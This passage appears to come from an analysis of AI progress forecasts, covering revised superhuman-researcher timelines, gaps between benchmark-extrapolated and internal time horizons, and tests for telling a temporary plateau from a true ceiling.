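The most aggressive forecasters now expect AI to pass human level in research without stopping. Lifland and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and later became more cautious about its dates. METR's findings at Anthropic changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather keep them and fire its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

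Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group's model had also given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. Such a large revision, based mainly on one heavily redacted report, is a reason to treat the new dates cautiously.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected because METR's tasks need little background knowledge and a company's own work needs a lot. More seriously, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October 2026. Four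 months is a short time to judge a trend, though, and the horizon was still growing, so this wasn't a plateau.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a slowdown unrelated to human-level ability. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and the post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A developer that spends 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total computation. METR's findings at Anthropic show no sign of this slowdown so far.

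### Telling a pseudo-plateau from a ceiling

The shape of a flattening curve is a poor guide to whether it will rise again. METR declines to fit its time-horizon data with curves that level off, partly because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the final level. A forecaster inside a flat stretch would struggle to predict the next rise, because the best system's scores contain no information about another method that hasn't caught up yet.

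Plotting each method separately can reveal one that is behind but improving faster. In the toy calculation, imitation stood at 95 in year 4 and was about to gain 2.5 points over the next year, while its rival stood at 72 and was gaining 18 a year. The 23-point gap was closing at 15.5 points a year, so a forecaster could have predicted that the plateau would end about a year and a half later. If no other method is gaining, a ceiling is more likely.

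The most promising method may be one that a company is still developing internally. In the summer of 2024, outsiders could see GPT-4o but not how well OpenAI's unreleased reasoning models were doing. METR had access to results from unreleased Anthropic models, and those results changed the assessment of progress in 2026. Forecasters without such access should give more weight to the chance that a flat stretch will end soon.

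Repeated attempts can also help show whether a flat score is a ceiling. If the model solves the task even once in a hundred tries, its score will probably rise, because reinforcement learning can reward that success. If it never succeeds, a ceiling is more likely but not certain, since the model that learned the factory puzzles also started with no successes.

Comparing fields can help identify the cause of a plateau. If scores level off near human level in drug research and company strategy but keep rising in mathematics and programming, slow feedback is a more likely cause than a general limit on what models can learn. A forecaster can then use how quickly results come in to estimate how long the plateau will last.

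METR's judgment tasks would be a good place to apply these tests, but the current scoring makes that difficult. A model scores zero when reviewers find none of its designs useful, so it could improve a great deal before its score changed. Reviewers could instead record how much work each design would need before they would use it. If that amount fell from one model to the next, judgment would be improving even if the number of useful designs stayed at zero.
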